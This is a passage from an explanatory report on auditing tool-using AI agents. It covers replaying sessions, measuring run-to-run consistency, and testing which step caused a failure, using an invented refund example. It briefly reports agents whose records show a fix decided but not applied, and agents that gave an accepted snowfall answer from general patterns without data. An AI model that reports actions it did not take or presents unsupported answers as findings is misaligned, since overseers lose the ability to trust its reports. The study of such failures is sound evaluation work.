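This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, although the agent has not changed. M also tends to be higher with few runs. If an agent chose between two answers by tossing a coin, three runs would give an average M of 75%, although both answers are equally likely.

All three measures treat any difference as a complete mismatch. Edit distance is a graded alternative that counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. But this score can penalize a harmless swap more than a missing check. If the agent in the seven-step refund session swaps the order lookup and the policy lookup, the score is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. If it skips the policy lookup, the score is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

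In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared runs using edit distance and a measure of how often each kind of action occurs, regardless of order. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. The kinds of actions each model took were similar from run to run, but their order varied much more.

### How often decisions and paths repeated

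Khatchadourian applied DFAH to 2,957 runs of two invented tasks. In one, the agent investigated alerts about suspicious transactions. In the other, it dealt with errors in financial data. These four of the 12 combinations of model and task show the range, with each figure giving the percentage of 50 cases in which all runs agreed:

| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
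|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

On the alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 always called the same set of tools for a given case, so its runs differed only in the order or repetition of calls. On the data errors, it called different sets of tools across runs in 44% of cases. In three cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but did not always reach the same decision.

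The table is a poor guide to which model is most consistent, because the Claude models ran at the provider's default temperature while the local models ran at zero. The 84% may also overstate how often Claude Sonnet 4 itself repeated its decisions. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* reports that the model's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data-error cases, and "quarantine" was also the scaffold's default.

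*DFAH-Bench* reports M instead of unanimity, which makes the same records look more consistent. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the data errors, agreement on the decision rises from 84% to 95%, and agreement on the order of tools rises from 26% to 67%.

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran two newer models three times on each of the 100 cases, this time keeping the arguments and results. These figures are also values of M:

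| Level | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases. The drop between the last two rows came entirely from differences in the arguments, because the simulated tools always returned the same response to the same request.

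One data-error case shows why a comparison should include the arguments of each tool call. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided each time to escalate the problem to a person. Its search for similar past errors found nothing in the first run, but a differently worded search in the other two found an entry recording 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. The first decision therefore rested on less evidence, but comparing only decisions and tool names would have made the three runs look identical.

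The same case also shows how strict the full comparison is. All three paths counted as different because the model worded its reason for escalating differently each time, even though it found the same evidence in the second and third runs.

Variation also depends on how much freedom the task gives the agent. In a separate test where every case required the same four lookups, two small local models repeated their decisions, arguments and results exactly in every usable case, which covered 792 of 800 runs.

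All these tasks are synthetic. Khatchadourian wrote the cases and simulated the tools, and no independent expert judged whether the agents' decisions were right. The results show that an agent can repeat a decision while taking a different path to it, but a bank or a shop cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent will do this.

### Harmless differences and repeated mistakes

An agent can take a different path without making an error, for example by looking up the order and the policy in the opposite sequence. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with several ways to solve a task may cope better with unexpected obstacles. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models had more solutions to choose from.

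Yagubyan found that when a model's runs of a task had similar tool sequences, 90% succeeded, compared with 61% when the sequences varied more. But part of this difference comes from Yagubyan's scoring, which counted a run as a failure if it omitted a required tool.

Path differences are still useful for choosing which runs a person should read. In *DFAH-Bench*'s older records, Khatchadourian found 122 cases in which all the runs reached the same decision but took different paths. In 17 cases only the order of calls changed, and in 58 the number of repeated calls changed. In the other 47, some runs used a tool that others did not, and 36 of these involved a tool for checking or carrying out an action. In one such case, Qwen 2.5 7B decided to fix an error automatically in all eight runs, but the records show it applying the fix in only seven.

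A repeated decision can also be wrong every time. One small model had to escalate any accounting difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, it chose "investigate" in all three runs, so its agreement was perfect. Khatchadourian also tested two AI checkers that decide whether a banking agent's proposed action may go ahead. Each judged 108 invented situations three times:

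| Checker | Average share of the most common verdict | Verdicts that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typed-choice | 98.7% | 54.5% |
| Generative | 93.1% | 82.6% |

The more consistent checker was wrong more often. Agreement can also be perfect when every record has the same gap, as in the earlier test that deleted tool calls.

The auditor therefore needs rules for the task as well as a comparison between runs. *DFAH-Bench* proposes sorting differences into harmless variation, possible failures of a control and unresolved cases, although nobody has tested how well this works. For the refund session, the auditor might sort them as follows:

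| Difference in the re-run | Category |
|---|---|
| The order and policy lookups swap places | Harmless |
| The agent issues a refund without reading the policy | Possible control failure |
| A reworded policy search returns a different page | Unresolved until the auditor compares the pages |

The auditor should write these rules before looking at the results and keep them unchanged with the saved runs. Anyone who doubts a score can then check it by applying the rules to those runs, without calling the model again. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) calls this trajectory rescoring.

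### What a replay report should state

The report should begin by describing the kind of re-run in plain words, because products' names for their modes can mislead. NovaFabric's "exact" mode runs nothing and only checks whether a recording meets certain conditions for exact repetition. Its "semantic" mode compares the wording of recorded responses, not their meaning.

Next, the report should state what the auditor held fixed. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, offer one scheme, which sorts tasks by what their replay preserves:

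| Replay class | What it uses | Where Zhong and colleagues apply it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Summary statistics | Short browser tasks, mainly for measuring performance |
| R1 | The recorded events and a fixed version of the program that scores them | Longer web tasks |
| R2 | A snapshot, or a manifest that identifies the exact code, environment and scoring program | Software tasks |

For the refund session, R1 would need the recorded events and the auditor's fixed scoring rules. R2 would also need the scaffold and order database as they were that day, but the numbers in the labels do not rank the tasks by difficulty. Neither label indicates whether the model generated new answers, so the report has to include that.

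Zhong and colleagues also attach to each run a record that includes the versions of the model, the prompt template, the scoring program and the program that interprets the model's output. An auditor who has restored a copy of the order database should report how closely it matches the original. *Trace2Eval* (2026) tests a restored environment by repeating the original tool calls in it, scoring how well each result matches the recorded one and averaging the scores. An average of 1 means the copy reproduced every result. In the refund session, the auditor would have to run this test in isolation, because one of the original calls issued a refund.

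The number of runs matters even for large tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing software. When they measured an agent's success rate from one run per task, it varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. A reported two-point improvement in a new version of the refund agent could therefore be due to chance alone.

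The report should also list excluded runs and explain why they were excluded. Of the 600 runs that Khatchadourian planned for July 2026, ten had unusable records, each from a different case. The rules required three valid runs per case, so he dropped all 30 runs of those ten cases and reported on 570. He also discloses that this left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data-error cases, one fewer than the planned minimum. Zhong and colleagues similarly account for all 2,114 of their results, though they used only 930.

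For the invented re-run of the refund session, the report might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of re-run | The model answered afresh; tool responses came from the recording |
| Held fixed | Ticket, order data, policy page, prompts, tool definitions, scaffold version, clock, requested model and temperature |
| Not controlled | The provider's hardware and the other requests on its servers |
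| Number of runs | 50 planned, 50 started |
| Comparison level | Arguments: the amount in the first refund request |
| Result | $120 in 31 of 46 runs (67%; 95% confidence interval 53% to 79%), $80 in 15 |
| Excluded runs | 4, which stopped before the refund request |
| Misses | 19: the 15 requests for $80 and 4 reworded lookups |
| Simulated steps | None |

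## Testing which step caused the outcome

In the invented re-run, the model requested $120 in 67% of the runs that reached the refund. The original refund was therefore not a rare accident, but this doesn't explain why the model chose $120 so often. To test an explanation, the auditor can change one part of the session and measure whether the model requests $120 less often.

Suppose the auditor suspects step 3, because the policy page gave the $80 limit only at the end of a long paragraph. The auditor runs 50 prefix replays from the policy lookup with the limit moved to the first line, then 50 with the original page. Each run ends at the refund request, so it needs no later tool responses.

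The model might also react to any edit at all. In a third set of 50 runs, the auditor therefore moves an unrelated sentence to the first line. These counts are invented:

| Policy page given to the model | Requests for $120 |
|---|---|
| Original page | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| $80 limit moved to the first line | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Delivery times moved to the first line | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Moving the limit reduced the $120 requests by 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36 to 67), while moving the delivery times made almost no difference. Without the runs that used the original page, an auditor could compare the edited runs only with the original session and would credit the edit with all 43 runs that avoided $120, although about 16 of them would probably have avoided it anyway.

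*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) defines the effect of a step in the same way:

θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | τ₁, …, τₜ₋₁]

Here Y is the outcome, a is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and τ₁ to τₜ₋₁ are the recorded steps before step t. If Y is 1 for a $120 request and 0 for anything else, the same calculation for the policy page gives 0.14 − 0.68 = −0.54. The calculation holds only the earlier steps fixed. Someone who judges step 3 from the whole transcript knows what happened afterwards, which can bias the judgement.

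In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about what in an agent's history caused a failure needs evidence from tests like this. Besides inert edits, they list repairing an earlier error, inserting a new one, and attributing the same text to a different source. For the last of these, the auditor could present a suspicious sentence from the ticket, unchanged, as a supervisor's note to test whether the model treats the two sources differently.

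### Redrawing steps with Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a system that automates such tests. It offers five interventions:

| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | Example in the refund session |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The same model answers the same prompt again | The model writes the policy search again |
| Force an action | A chosen action replaces the model's | The agent requests $80 |
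| Replace a tool response | The model reads a different result | The policy page has the limit on the first line |
| Edit the context | The earlier messages change | The ticket loses a suspicious sentence |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step | A newer model handles the refund |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. The system runs the continuation several times and reports how much the rate of bad outcomes changed, with a confidence interval.

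The system redraws each step in turn to find the one that caused a failure. The results are easy to misread because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the model requests $80 in 16 of 50 runs when the auditor redraws its first action, reading the ticket, and also in 16 of 50 runs when the auditor redraws only the refund request. The first action would then seem to matter as much as the refund decision, even if it had no influence on the amount.

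Shah deals with this by choosing the last step where a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the refund session, redrawing the email at step 5 cannot change the amount, so the last such step is the model call at step 4 that requested the refund. Shah calls this the point of commitment, because the outcome is settled after it.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tried the rule on a mathematical model of a four-step session. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin tosses that give 0 or 1. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3, so steps 0 and 2 have no influence. In the run under investigation, steps 1 and 3 both gave 1. Mahale calculated the effect of redrawing each step in two ways:

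| Redrawn step | Role | Effect with new random numbers afterwards | Effect with the original random numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieves information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Acts on the information | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the useless step 0 has the same effect as the decisive step 1. Keeping the original random numbers removes this problem, because a later step then changes only if its input changes.

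In 60 random runs of this model, the commitment rule always picked step 3, while the method that keeps the original random numbers found the largest effect at step 1 in 52 runs. Mahale does not count this against the rule, because the two methods answer different questions. The rule finds where the outcome became fixed, and the other method finds the step whose own choice made the difference. But Shah wanted to avoid blaming a step that merely carries out an earlier decision, and in this model the rule picks such a step. Auditors should state which of the two questions their finding answers.

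A step can influence the outcome and still show an effect of zero. In about one run in ten, step 3 did the opposite of step 1. If step 3 keeps its original random number in such a run, it always does the opposite, so the average of the two steps is 0.5 whatever step 1 does. Step 1 then shows no effect because its direct influence and its influence through step 3 cancel out. A step also shows no effect if the model gives the same output every time. Redrawing its refund request 50 times changes nothing, even if the request decided the outcome. The auditor should therefore report how often the redrawn action differed from the original, and force a different action if it never did.

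Customers of a hosted model usually cannot reuse its random numbers, but they can still edit the policy page and compare the results with a control, as in the invented test.

### Sharing credit between steps

Testing one step at a time can also mislead when two mistakes cause a failure only together. Suppose the agent refunds too much only if it opens an outdated policy page and then skips a final check of the amount. Correcting either mistake would prevent the overpayment, so each appears fully responsible.

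Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Let v be the probability of the bad outcome when some steps keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest. If each redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, then:

- v = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the agent redraws both steps
- v = 0.3 if it redraws one
- v = 1 if it redraws neither

Restoring a step's original mistake raises v from 0.09 to 0.3 if the other step is redrawn, and from 0.3 to 1 if the other step keeps its mistake. The step's share is the average of the two increases:

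½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Causal Agent Replay gives each step a share of the total difference between keeping both mistakes and redrawing both steps. In an artificial test where the true total was 0.91, it estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps responsible, and about zero for a third. Redrawing one step at a time would give each of the two responsible steps an effect of 0.7, for an impossible total of 1.4.

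Shah validated both methods only on synthetic cases with known answers. The demonstrations use mocked tools, and the system does not cover real tools with side effects. The system is also meant to measure how often replayed actions match the originals, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah gives no figure for this.

### Repairs that may be luck

Another way to test a suspected mistake is to correct it and see whether the session then succeeds. Luan and colleagues did this with SymTrace on the 536 failed sessions they had used to test replay. A program looked for four symptoms: a broken task rule, repeated actions, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between the agent's plan and what it did. A language model then confirmed or rejected each suspicion.

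SymTrace replayed the session to the first strongly suspected step, using its strict matching of requests. It then added an instruction that described the symptoms and the evidence for them, and let the agents continue live. The researchers compared this with five other methods:

| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected step, specific instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
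| Full rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun, reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun, with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Random step, general instruction | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step, general instruction | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted method did best in all three agent frameworks, despite having only one attempt. But it differed from the random-step method in both the choice of step and the instruction, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The study also had no control that continued from the same suspected step without an instruction.

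Such a control matters because outcomes often change by chance between reruns. The researchers reran 54 sessions that had originally succeeded, three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 sessions failed at least once. An unchanged agent can also complete a task it once failed, so a successful rerun does not prove a repair. In the invented policy test, the model avoided $120 in 32% of the runs with the original page, so one $80 request after a software update would be weak evidence that the update worked.

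A rerun can also produce the accepted answer without fixing the original fault. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they retrieved lacked the data. In a full rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator counted this as a repair, although the agents still had no data.

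Rules that need only one success are especially vulnerable to chance. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as responsible if any of three proposed replacements turns failure into success. With a 32% chance of success on each attempt, three useless replacements would produce at least one success 69% of the time (1 − 0.68³). The rule is more reliable when the rest of the program always gives the same result for the same input. On three of its four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* also predicted the outcome of each replacement instead of running it, so those repairs are weaker evidence.

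### The control replay in ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* includes the missing control. Its test environment simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, adjust stock and send emails. In its after-the-fact track, a second model reads the complete record of a session and is told that the session failed, but not why. It must then choose one step and one replacement action.

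The program restores the environment to the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It then runs five control replays, which repeat the agent's original action at the same step before the agent continues afresh. The score is

(successes after the replacement) / 5 − (successes after the original action) / 5

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures, which they had chosen because the agents rarely recovered unaided. When the agents restarted just before their first irreversible action, they succeeded in an average of 3.5% of continuations. When a program picked steps at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% succeeded. The chance of unaided recovery depends heavily on where the replay starts, so the control has to start from the same step as the replacement.

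The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8%, which was 51.3 points above its control (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). The lowest of the 13 scores was 32.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the results do not support a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and one of them gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised that setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

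### Why a repair need not identify the cause

One of the 62 failures resembles the refund session. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed several corrections:

| Replacement | Models | Successes | Control successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
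| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up one order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Changing the email worked best, but looking up an order nine steps earlier may also have helped. Changing the refund at step 42 appears to have done harm, which can be seen only by comparing it with the control. Five continuations are too few to be sure about the smaller differences. Even if a replacement had no effect, a gap as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance about one time in six.

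An effective repair can come long after the original mistake. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, an auditor could repair the session by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Correcting the payment would work almost every time, but it would not explain why the agent chose the wrong amount.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, also found that several changes could each repair the same failure. They reviewed 29 failed sessions in which people had labelled the decisive mistake, and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could fail for its own reason.

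Some failures have no single decisive step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from many points in their failed sessions and estimated the chance of success from each. They ran an average of 331 continuations per session for their main agent. In 17 of that agent's 47 failures, one drop in the estimated chance of success accounted for at least half of the total loss, and in the other 30 the loss was spread over more steps. The largest drop usually came early, often when the agent read something and settled on a wrong diagnosis, before it had edited any code.

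Asking a model to read the transcript was a poor substitute for these measurements. Four leading models marked what they considered the first mistake in the same 47 sessions. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only seven of the 162 marks were on the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful sessions.

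Shen and colleagues found it easier to tell when a session was beyond recovery than to find the exact step that caused it to fail. If all 24 continuations from a given point fail, the chance of success from there is probably below about 10%. In simulations based on their measurements, the full procedure found the exact step where the chance of success dropped most only 28% of the time.

For the refund session, the auditor should therefore report the change and its effect: "Moving the $80 limit to the first line reduced $120 requests from 68% to 14%." This is more accurate than "Step 3 caused the overpayment", because removing a sentence from the ticket might have had a similar effect.

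### Restoring the starting point

This comparison requires an environment that can be restored, because an agent may leave the recorded path soon after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed a web agent's first chosen action. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered sessions in only 28% of pairs, and the two sessions were often on different pages.

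Even in a test environment, whether a restoration counts as successful depends on what the auditor checks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed sessions in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They tried two ways of handling random numbers and counted the sessions that matched the original:

| What had to match | Original settings | Random numbers reset before every step |
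|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches under the original settings were differences in printed login tokens. Copies that match at one moment can still differ later. In one case, two restored copies passed every check, then stored different data after the same password-reset request because their random-number generators were at different positions.

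Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar fault in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies of each state had matching hashes and behaved alike, but in 9 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run. That number rose to 20 when tools failed more often. Saving the position of the random-number generator removed the differences. Comparing restored copies only with each other would miss this fault, and so would checking only the final scores, which matched in every case. An auditor should therefore continue an unedited copy and compare it with the original session.

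Some sessions cannot pass such a check. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 coding sessions for their main agent and dropped the rest because the recorded commands printed values that changed from run to run. Their findings therefore cover only sessions that repeat exactly.
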